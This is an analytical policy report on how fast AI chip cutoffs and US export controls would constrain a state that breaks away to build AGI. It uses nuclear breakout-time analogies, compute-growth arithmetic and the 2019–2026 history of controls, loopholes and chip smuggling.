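# How quickly chip cutoffs and sanctions take effect, compared with how quickly a state could build AGI

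## What a chip cutoff is meant to do, and what breakout time means

In a chip cutoff, the states and companies that control the supply of AI chips refuse to let a particular country have any more. This is one way to enforce international agreements on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Governments might agree to build AGI together or to limit how far anyone goes towards it, and in either case they need a penalty for a member that leaves to build AGI alone. A cutoff is an obvious candidate because AI developers need chips in great numbers and very few firms can make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips that would support an international AI agency. Scher, Abecassis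 and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have a coalition led by the United States and China withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from countries outside the agreement, with economic sanctions and harsher measures in reserve.

Suppose several states run a joint AGI project, with inspectors in each other's data centres. One member, the defector, expels the inspectors and announces that it will carry on alone. Its partners stop all chip deliveries the same day. After a month, the defector has lost only one month's deliveries, and every chip it had installed still runs. After a year it has lost a year's deliveries, which is a great deal in an industry growing this fast, and after three years it lacks most of the computing power it would otherwise have had. But if the chips it started with were enough to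 reach AGI in ten months, the losses of the second and third years come too late to stop it.

### Why AI needs special chips, and who makes them

A modern AI model consists of hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights. To train a model, developers pass enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjust the weights after each batch to make its outputs slightly less wrong. Running the finished model is called inference, and it uses the weights to compute an answer for each user or automated agent without changing them. Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip does thousands of those multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few.

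A big training run ties up thousands of chips together for weeks or months. Inference is easier to split among smaller groups of chips, and the need for it grows with the number of users. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the training of GPT-4 at roughly 25,000 chips and cites expert estimates that a single leading model could take millions by 2030. Developers also use compute (computing power) for experiments, and *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, counts research, training and inference together. Much the same chips can do all of this work, so a defector that has lost its deliveries can move chips from serving paying customers to training.

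A leading AI chip has three components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the die and supply data fast enough to keep it running. Advanced packaging connects the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designs its chips but has other companies manufacture them. TSMC of Taiwan makes the dies and does the packaging, while SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the memory.

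The supply chain for advanced chips has little slack. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication capacity. Four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of both high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging capacity in 2025. Memory is in the shortest supply. All three makers are effectively sold out, and Epoch AI reports that the shortage should last through 2027. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expected Nvidia to buy from all three for its next generation of chips because no single supplier could meet its needs.

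ASML, a Dutch company one step further back in the supply chain, is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on silicon. TSMC uses them to make Nvidia's chips, and the Dutch have blocked their sale to China since 2019 under American pressure, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). In June 2026 US officials worried that one had reached China anyway. ASML denied it, Shah, Dey and Peverieri reported for Reuters in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*. The company says it knows the location of all 340 machines it has ever produced, an inventory that makers of other strategic goods would probably struggle even to attempt. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* adds that ASML had repeatedly asked for evidence and received none.

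How soon a cutoff affects the defector depends on where the partners cut this chain. If they stop finished chips at the border, the defector misses its next delivery. If they stop only the manufacture of new dies, chips already in production can keep arriving for months, because TSMC makes a die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before, according to Epoch AI. Withholding lithography machines makes it harder for the defector to build a replacement industry later, but doesn't reduce its chip imports this year.

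A cutoff also requires at least the governments of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to act together, and they do not always agree. In November 2026 the Dutch government formally rejected the MATCH Act, a bipartisan American bill to tighten controls on semiconductor exports, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). That was a peacetime trade dispute, and the Dutch might well move faster against a state that had just expelled inspectors from an AGI project, but having few suppliers does not guarantee a quick decision.

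### Counting compute

AI chips differ so much in computing power that they are usually counted in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 chip. A chip's H100e value is its on-paper speed in 8-bit operations, a coarse and fast kind of arithmetic that suits AI, divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second, the reference figure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A chip with twice that speed counts as two H100e. The unit leaves out memory and networking, and on-paper speed can overstate a chip's real performance, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cautions about chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

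China appears much further behind the United States when AI chips are measured by computing power, in H100e, than when they are counted. CSIS projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million, about three times as many. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute in H100e at that date, while five American companies owned over 70%. The two estimates also differ because the CSIS projection included Nvidia deliveries that tighter American rules then interrupted. Neither figure includes smuggled chips or chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

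Chips also take time to go into use after they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that cumulative sales reached about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that 16 million H100e were operating, assuming a chip takes about three months to go from sale to use.

The chips a state already has are its stock, and the new chips arriving each month are its flow. A cutoff stops the flow but leaves the stock alone. How much that hurts depends on how fast the flow was growing, and it has been growing very fast. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all AI compute even if no chip had ever worn out. So a state that bought chips in step with the world until it was cut off two years ago would now have well under half the compute it would otherwise have had. The same growth helps a state that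 defects now, because it starts with a far bigger stock than it would have had two years ago.

### Breakout time

Breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control, is the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb if it dropped all restraint. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, puts that amount at about 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium.

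The term became well known through the negotiations with Iran. Before an interim deal in 2013, Iran was two or three months from that quantity, according to Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). It was running more than 10,000 centrifuges and held about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20%. Reaching 20% takes about nine tenths of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. The 2015 deal capped enrichment at 3.67%, the stockpile at 300 kilograms and the working centrifuges at 5,060. Together these limits lengthened breakout time to about twelve months, an estimate that US intelligence repeated in January 2019 (Arms Control Association, 2021).

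In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a former senior IAEA safeguards official treats the one-year breakout time as the time needed to detect a violation plus the time needed to act on it. American officials thought a year was long enough to organise a diplomatic or military response, according to another Washington Institute analysis. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* lists two other parts of the arrangement, prompt detection by inspectors and a mechanism for punishing cheating. Without those, a long breakout time would only delay a weapon.

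Critics accepted the method but disputed the numbers. The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* argued, based on eleven years of dealing with Iran, that detection and response would probably take longer than the deal allowed. Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb* estimated that months could pass before the director of national intelligence was sure enough of the evidence to bring a case to the president. Such delays look like the more serious worry for AI too, where a violation may be software running in a building that looks like any other data centre.

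For AI, breakout time is the time a defector needs to get from the capability it has when it breaks away to a stated dangerous or decisive level. The level must be stated because AI has no equivalent of the 25-kilogram threshold that nuclear inspectors use. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that AI's strategic value is continuous rather than binary. Nuclear breakout time can also cause confusion, because it covers producing the material but not building the weapon. The Arms Control Association cites a leaked 2020 Israeli assessment that Iran would need six months for the material and about two years for the bomb.

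There are two larger reasons to be careful with the analogy. One is that AI progress can speed itself up. A capable AI model can help design and train its successor, whereas a stockpile of uranium does not improve the centrifuges. Scher and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems doing AI research produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by two thirds each year. At that rate, a defector with a fixed stock of chips could after two years train a model that would have needed nine times as many chips at the start, though a country shut out of other people's research might not keep up the pace. The closer the joint project gets to AGI, the less time a departing member needs to finish alone, just as Iran needed less time to make weapons-grade uranium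 once it had a stockpile enriched to 20%.

The other reason is that large stocks of chips already exist. Iran had never built a bomb, and the 2015 deal kept its stockpile below the amount needed for one. No comparable limit applies to AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that the chips now in the world could make breakout time too short for others to step in. They write that if governments decommissioned those chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They choose monitoring instead so that existing AI can stay in use. They would track down old chips as well as new ones, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. For the same reason, a country's stock may still be large enough to build AGI after a cutoff, even as it shrinks every month as a share of the world's compute.

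### The timing test

With the terms in place, the condition for a cutoff to arrive in time is short:

time to notice + time to decide + cutoff lag < breakout time

The time to notice runs from the defector's first move until its partners know about it. The time to decide runs from then until they order the cutoff. The cutoff lag runs from the order until the defector has materially less compute than it would otherwise have had.

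This report takes the time needed to notice a violation as given, because how well inspectors and intelligence agencies can spot one is a large subject of its own. That time is close to zero when a government publicly expels inspectors, but it could be very long for a covert AI project. Samore, writing about Iran, calls the nuclear equivalent of such a project a "sneak out", as opposed to an open breakout at declared sites.

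Suppose, with invented figures, that the partners need one month to notice, three to decide and twelve more for the cutoff to take effect, which is sixteen months in total. The cutoff would then take effect with eight months to spare if the breakout time were two years, but four months too late if it were one year, the kind of margin that the Iran deal provided.

A cutoff that meets this condition leaves the defector with less compute than it would have had, but the defector may still have enough to finish later. The compute needed for the final stage of development is much harder to estimate than a delivery schedule.

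### Preventing, delaying and punishing

So it matters whether the partners want to prevent AGI or only delay it. To prevent it, they must act in time and leave the defector with too little compute to finish at all. Delaying it is easier, because the defector only has to finish later than it otherwise would. The partners can use the extra months to negotiate, strengthen their defences or build AGI first. CSIS judges the American controls on China by roughly this standard of delay, with the goal of raising the barriers to entry rather than achieving a perfect embargo. It expects China to be able to patch together large clusters of chips in the near term, but to run into trouble once a leading model takes millions of them.

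The third aim is to penalize defection, which a cutoff can do even if it comes too late to affect the race. A country without new chips loses computing power for its businesses, universities and armed forces as well as for its AGI project. If its government expects those losses, it may never defect. But this deters only a government that would still care about the losses if it won the race. CSIS describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach AGI will found a "hundred-year dynasty". Anyone who believes that will see a few years without imported chips as a small loss in comparison.

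Iran's later history shows that sanctions can achieve some of these aims and fail at others. According to doc.surf's *Iran nuclear deal*, the United States left the deal in 2018 and imposed sanctions that cut Iran off from the international financial system. The sanctions came at a heavy cost to Iran, yet by June 2020 estimates of its breakout time had fallen from twelve months to between three and six. The Institute for Science and International Security later put it at zero in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*. In 2020 the Arms Control Association read Iran's breaches of the deal as careful, reversible steps to win sanctions relief. On that reading, the sanctions did influence Tehran, but they gave it a reason to move closer to the bomb.

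## The arithmetic of a cutoff: chips already held and chips no longer arriving

Since a cutoff leaves the installed chips running, all it takes from a defector is growth. Two quantities are enough to measure that loss. Let S be the defector's stock at the cutoff, and let G be the number by which the stock would have multiplied each year if deliveries had continued. After t years the defector would have had S × G^t, and it still has S. Its share of the compute it would otherwise have had is therefore

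share = S / (S × G^t) = 1 / G^t

S cancels out, so the share falls equally fast for a small country and a large one. If the stock would have doubled every year, the defector's share falls to a half after one year and a quarter after two. This assumes for now that no chips leak through, none wear out and the defector makes none of its own.

### How fast AI compute grows

In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Each year, chips would become 1.35 times as efficient and factories would produce 1.65 times as many, limited by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

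Growth has so far been faster than that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. The flow of new chips has grown a little more slowly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts its growth in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, at roughly sixfold.

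The two rates are compatible, because a surge in the flow of new chips makes the stock grow faster than the flow for a while. Suppose the stock triples from 1 to 3 in a year, so that year's flow is 2. If the flow then grows 2.5 times a year, the next two years add 5 and 12.5 chips to the stock, bringing it to 8 and then 20.5. The stock therefore grows 2.7 times and then 2.6 times, gradually approaching 2.5. So 2.5 is a fair value for G at present, though slightly low for the next year or two.

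At that rate, after six months the defector has 63% of the compute it would otherwise have had, falling to 40% after one year and 16% after two. Dean's growth factor of 2.25 a year gives 67%, 44% and 20%. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

G may not stay this high. Dean expected a shortage of processed silicon to slow the growth in chip production to about 1.25 times a year after 2027. With the same gains in efficiency, G would be about 1.7 and a defector would still have 59% after a year, so a cutoff does more damage when chip production is growing quickly.

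H100e also measures only arithmetic speed, and newer chips have improved more in other ways. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that on-paper compute grew 2.6 times, while the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6 times. If that pace held, a defector stuck with its old chips would after one year have only 22% of the agent capacity it would otherwise have had. That could matter a good deal to a project that relies on AI agents for its research.

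### How long a cutoff delays a project

Governments that want to delay AGI care less about the defector's share of chips than about when it would finish. A stock-year is the work that the defector's whole stock of chips, S, does in one year. After a cutoff the stock is constant, so a project that needs B stock-years takes B years.

Without a cutoff the stock keeps growing, and each month does more work than the one before. Adding up the work over T years gives (G^T − 1) / ln G stock-years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Setting this equal to B and solving for T gives the time the project would have taken:

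T = ln(1 + B × ln G) / ln G

The delay is B − T. For four sizes of project it comes to this:

| Work needed (B) | Time with cutoff | Time without, G = 2.5 | Delay, G = 2.25 | Delay, G = 2.5 | Delay, G = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 stock-years | 3 months | 2.7 months | 8 days | 9 days | 11 days |
| 1 stock-year | 12 months | 8.5 months | 3.2 months | 3.5 months | 3.9 months |
| 2 stock-years | 24 months | 13.6 months | 9.7 months | 10.4 months | 11.3 months |
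| 5 stock-years | 60 months | 22.5 months | 3.0 years | 3.1 years | 3.3 years |

These are illustrations, since nobody knows how many stock-years AGI would take, but they show that the delay depends far more on B than on G. The cutoff barely delays a project that needs three months of computing on the existing stock, because few new chips would have arrived in that time, and most of them near the end. For short projects the delay is roughly B² × ln G / 2, so halving B cuts the delay to about a quarter.

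The share of chips can therefore make the defector's position look worse than it is. After one year at G = 2.5, the defector has 40% of the chips it would have had, but it has done 61% of the computing, because the gap was narrower for most of the year.

B also depends on the size of the stock. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A project that needed 0.25 stock-years in the United States would therefore need 1.8 in China. At G = 2.5, a cutoff would delay the United States by nine days and China by nearly nine months, assuming that each country put all its chips into the project.

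No country now puts all its compute into AGI development, so a defector could make up for lost chips by giving its project a larger share of the national stock. Dean assumed that about a fifth of the compute China used in late 2024 went to AGI development. Raising the project's share from 20% to 50% would give it 2.5 times as much compute, enough to offset a whole year of lost growth. Companies' compute already grows faster than the world's stock when they take a bigger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips to 1.7 million during 2025.

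The formula overstates what the defector can do, because it treats half as many chips running for twice as long as equivalent, while the largest training runs need a great many chips working together. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a defector that held the record at the cutoff and could not enlarge its site would have about 30% of the record a year later. It might still link several sites together, with some loss of efficiency.

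### Backlogs, failures, leaks and home production

**Orders in transit.** Some of the chips a defector has bought will not yet be running. The estimate that 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide are running assumes a three-month lag before chips start running. With a six-month lag, Epoch AI estimates that about 12 million are running. A defector with a similar backlog could expand its running stock by 25% to 67% after the cutoff without receiving another chip.

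With a three-month backlog, growth continues as normal for three months and then stops. After a year, the defector has 50% of its expected compute instead of 40%. The delay to a one-stock-year project falls from three and a half months to about six weeks, and the delay to a quarter-stock-year project disappears. But the partners may still be able to stop part of the backlog. Nvidia can book a sale when it ships chips to a server maker, so the sales figures may include chips that the final buyer has not yet received.

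The backlog also adds about three months to the cutoff lag. If "materially less compute" means a fifth less, the lag grows from about three months to six. If it means half as much, the lag grows from nine months to twelve.

Chips wear out, and after a cutoff the defector cannot replace them. Epoch AI considers a lifespan of three to six years likely. But most chips in use are young, because sales have grown so fast. If the flow had been growing 2.5 times a year and every chip lasted exactly three years, the defector would lose about 10% of its stock in the first year, 36% by the end of the second and all of it by the end of the third. If every chip lasted six years, it would lose less than 1% in the first year and only 6% by the end of the third. Owners also retire working chips when better ones come along, but a defector that couldn't get better ones would probably keep its old ones running.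 Failures therefore seem to help the partners only a little for the first year or two, and possibly a lot after that.

**Leaks.** Some chips will get through, by smuggling or through rented data centres abroad. Let L be the fraction of the normal flow that still arrives. The share becomes

share = L + (1 − L) / G^t

If 10% of the chips the defector would have received still leaked through (an invented figure), it would have 46% of its expected compute after one year and 24% after two, and never less than 10%. The leak makes little difference to a short project but a large one to a long project. It cuts the delay to a one-stock-year project from 3.5 months to 2.8, and the delay to a five-stock-year project from 3.1 years to 1.4. The effect grows because the flow it is a share of grows quickly, and after three years the leak alone exceeds the entire flow at the time of the cutoff. To keep supplying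 10%, smugglers would have to multiply their volumes by 2.5 every year, which would be hard. A leak of fixed size would matter much less.

**Home production.** Chips from the defector's own factories count the same way, since it would have had them with or without the cutoff. If they made up a fifth of its new compute and kept growing at the world's pace, it would have 52% of its expected compute after one year and 33% after two. Unlike a leak, these factories are legal where they operate and can expand openly, and a cutoff gives them every customer in the country. But production can stall if they depend on foreign machines or memory.

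**Better algorithms** reduce the work a project needs, so they change B rather than the stock. Suppose that, with or without the cutoff, the defector's algorithms improve at the pace Scher and colleagues cite, which cuts the work needed by two thirds each year. A project that would need five stock-years with the algorithms available when the defector broke away then takes 1.7 years after a cutoff and 1.2 years without one. The delay shrinks from 3.1 years to six months, a bigger change than a 10% leak makes. The delay would be longer if isolation slowed the improvement in algorithms.

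### From a missing chip to a weaker model

The partners are worried about what the defector builds with its compute, and a cutoff affects that even later than it affects the compute itself. Erich Grunewald, who has researched chip controls, estimated the delays in a 2025 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*. He estimated that a developer needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, and another 6 to 18 months to develop and train a model on them. The two ranges add up to between one year and two and a half, though he summarised the total as one to two years. Running existing models on new chips takes less time because it requires no training.

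The delay depends on what the partners withhold:

| Controlled good | When controls imposed in 2025 would start to affect Chinese AI models, by Grunewald's estimate |
|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | 2027 |
| High-bandwidth memory and chip-design software | Probably in between |
| Chipmaking machines | Around 2030 |

A cutoff of chipmaking machines takes longest to have an effect. A machine withheld today would have gone into a factory that might not be finished for years, and the factory's chips would then have needed time for installation and training. Grunewald estimated that a factory takes two to three years to build in Taiwan and four in Arizona. The post's author replied that TSMC had announced its Arizona plant in May 2020 and needed five years to start production. The 2019 ban on selling EUV machines to China offers a rough check on the delay, since Grunewald thought its effect on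 Chinese chipmaking was apparent by 2023.

These are one person's estimates from a comment thread, but they changed the mind of the post's author, who had claimed that if AI takes off soon, it is too late for chip policy to matter. He came to accept the dates of 2027 and 2030, but added that controls on chipmaking machines would still be irrelevant to anyone who expected the decisive events in 2029 or 2030. That objection seems right for a breakaway AGI project, because a project that finishes in two years will have used chips made on machines already in place.

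A sudden cutoff of finished chips could act somewhat faster than Grunewald's range suggests. He counts from the start of the purchase, but partners who stop shipments at the border also block chips that the defector ordered months earlier and would only have had to install. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it took only weeks. If installation takes a few weeks to three months and building a model takes 6 to 18 months, the first missing shipment would affect new models after roughly 7 to 21 months.

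Even then, the effect would be slight at first, because one missing shipment is small compared with the defector's stock of chips. The defector would keep releasing models trained on chips it already had, and those models would probably keep getting better. A strong new model ten months after the cutoff would be poor evidence that the cutoff had failed, since the defector might have trained it entirely on chips that arrived before the cutoff began. In that first year, the partners would learn more from counting the chips that still got through.

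## How long the rules took to close: US export controls from 2022 to 2026

The arithmetic so far is based on a cutoff that happens in a day. The closest real example, the American effort to keep advanced AI chips from China, has taken more than four years and is still unfinished. Its main tool is export controls, rules that require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Several times, after BIS closed one route, companies found another that BIS took a year or more to close.

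### Huawei and EUV machines, 2019 to 2020

The United States first targeted a single company, Huawei, which it put on its Entity List in May 2019. Suppliers need a licence to sell American goods to firms on the list. Most chips made abroad fell outside the restriction, so TSMC kept making Huawei's own designs in Taiwan. In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed authority over chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools, but it gave those factories 120 days to finish work in progress. Huawei could still buy other firms' standard chips until BIS stopped that too in August. TSMC's deliveries ended in mid-September 2020, 16 months after the listing, and Huawei had stockpiled chips during the last four months.

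The Dutch block on EUV machines left no such gap. The Dutch government never let ASML ship the machine a Chinese chipmaker had ordered, so there was no existing trade to wind down and no installed machine to keep running.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

BIS extended the controls to AI chips for the whole of China on 7 October 2022. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the same package covered chip-design software, chipmaking machines and the parts needed to build those machines. A chip needed a licence only if it reached two limits. The first was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, so an H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). The second limit was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

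Nvidia therefore had to stay below only one of the limits. About a month after the rule came out, it announced the A800, a version of the H100's predecessor with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. By the spring of 2023 it also had the H800, an H100 altered in the same way. Both chips kept their full speed at AI arithmetic. CSIS faults BIS for relying on link speed, which was easy to get around, and for underestimating what a developer could do with many weaker chips. BIS dropped the link-speed test on 17 October 2023, which brought both chips under control twelve months after the original rule.

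The October 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800 if they had a high performance density, meaning TPP divided by die area. This was meant to stop companies from selling many small, efficient chips in place of one big one. Nvidia kept the H20 under the density limit by using a die as large as the H100's and cutting the TPP to just under 2,400. The reduced computing power made the H20 a poor chip for training, but it was good for running finished models because it reads data from memory slightly faster than an H100 does.

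In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the limits, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The trade press had already described the H20 by then. BIS controlled the H20 in April 2025, 16 months after her warning and a year and a half after the rule the chip was designed to fit.

Epoch AI estimates that China imported nearly $18 billion worth of H20s, or roughly 1.4 million chips. Each does about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100, so together they equal about 220,000 H100e. Going by Epoch AI's other estimates, Chinese companies owned a little over a million H100e at the end of 2025, so about a fifth of that computing power came through this one gap in the rules.

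### The H20 and H200 reversals

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence, and the requirement applied at once. Nvidia warned investors that it might lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders it could no longer sell. In July the government told the company that it would grant the licences after all.

By then China's own government had become the main obstacle to H20 sales. At the end of July it summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip and pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, and H20 sales never recovered. According to Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Beijing later approved foreign chips selectively, sometimes reportedly on condition that the buyer also bought Chinese ones in a ratio of 70 to 30. They expect China to use American chips as a stopgap while its own production grows.

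President Trump then went further and said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. This chip does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so each one counts as a full H100e. BIS wrote the policy into its rules on 13 January 2026, and would now judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Tang and Tran list the conditions. Sellers had to certify that the exports would not delay American orders, and total shipments to China could not exceed half the equivalent shipments to users in the United States. Buyers had to identify who would use the chips, including anyone using them remotely. Every chip also had to pass through an American testing laboratory on its way from Taiwan, which allowed the government to collect a 25% tariff. Some researchers estimated that China could buy just under a million H200s on these terms.

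Far fewer chips arrived than BIS approved. Companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The approved chips alone would have nearly doubled the AI compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. But the records, dated 11 May, list them all as "Approved, not shipped". AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" so far.

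In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The US government had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but the Chinese government wanted the chips kept outside the mainland and told companies they could send them to Hong Kong. Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

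Sales picked up in the autumn and then stopped. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed products of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At an assumed $27,000 a chip, that would be about 90,000 chips, or two fifths of the compute in all the H20s that China ever imported. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping these products. She gave no reason, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia stopped shipping although the licensing policy had not changed, and a supplier can do that faster than any government can write a rule.

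### Memory and third countries

Two other gaps lasted longer because BIS had no rule covering them. The 2022 rule restricted AI chips but not the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they use. In December 2024, 26 months later, BIS banned sales to China of HBM2E, an enhanced second-generation type, and anything more advanced. CSIS reports that Chinese memory makers had not yet mastered HBM2E and that Huawei's best AI processors still depended on Samsung for it.

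The same December 2024 package addressed two gaps in the earlier rules. American suppliers could not equip the advanced-chip factory of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, but they could equip the older-chip factory next to it. An automated overhead track carried silicon wafers between the two, so in practice they were one factory. BIS told exporters to treat connected buildings as a warning sign. It also extended its rules to chipmaking machines built outside the United States, because companies could until then legally sell China machines from foreign plants that they could not have shipped from American ones.

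The gap in third countries stayed open longest. The 2022 controls mainly covered buyers in China. In October 2023, BIS added licence requirements for 43 more countries to prevent diversion, the resale of legally bought chips to prohibited buyers, but Singapore and Malaysia were not on that list. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

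The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, exporters could not be sure which parts of the old guidance still applied, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One dispute was over whether sellers needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that they did. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that the subsidiaries may have been able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence for a year and a half, though Trump administration officials dispute that this gap existed.

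BIS finally filed the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion", as *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt. A seller anywhere in the world also needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing, or about 760 H100s by the formula above. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, until mid-February 2027, and some shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive.

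| Date of rule | What it closed | What stayed open | Months until the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | American goods for Huawei | Chips made abroad for Huawei | 16 |
| October 2022 | Chips with both fast arithmetic and fast links, for China | A800 and H800 | 12 |
| October 2022 | The same | HBM | 26 |
| October 2022 | The same | Sales to third countries | 12 for 43 countries, 49 for five more |
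| October 2023 | A800, H800 and other chips above lower limits | H20 | 18, then reopened after 3 |
| January 2026 | Nothing: BIS relaxed its policy | Licensed H200s | Still open, though Nvidia stopped shipping after 10 |
| November 2026 | Chips for five third countries and for large data centres serving Chinese firms | Existing data centres, until February 2027, and countries not on the list | Still open |

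Every gap in the table that BIS closed had lasted at least a year, while Nvidia took about a month to announce the A800 and a few months to start selling the H20. Each gap left open only one kind of product or one route, so China could not buy freely during that time. These gaps are leaks in the sense used in the previous section, and the cutoff as a whole began to constrain China before BIS had closed them.

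### Who checks where the chips go

Enforcing the rules also takes staff, and BIS has long had few. For years it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. Much of the checking has fallen to Nvidia, which earns money from the sales it is supposed to police.

Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought its chips, in June 2025, but the American government did not require a licence for shipments to Singapore until 17 months later. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, explained Nvidia's decision to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He had resigned in November over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive and returned 11 days later. Huang said that when Nvidia's staff inspected Megaspeed's data centres, they got the impression that the company did not want them to look at some of the boxes. He said he did not believe that Megaspeed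 had diverted chips, and maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. However, he said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

Huang told the senators that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips. In February, Tang and Tran described Nvidia software that can show which country a chip is in but cannot switch it off. The software appeared to work only on Blackwell-class chips. Early location systems were accurate to within a few hundred miles. That is too imprecise to show which country a chip is in when it is near a border, but it would help a small agency decide which missing chips to look for first.

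The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some such check for exported AI chips. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

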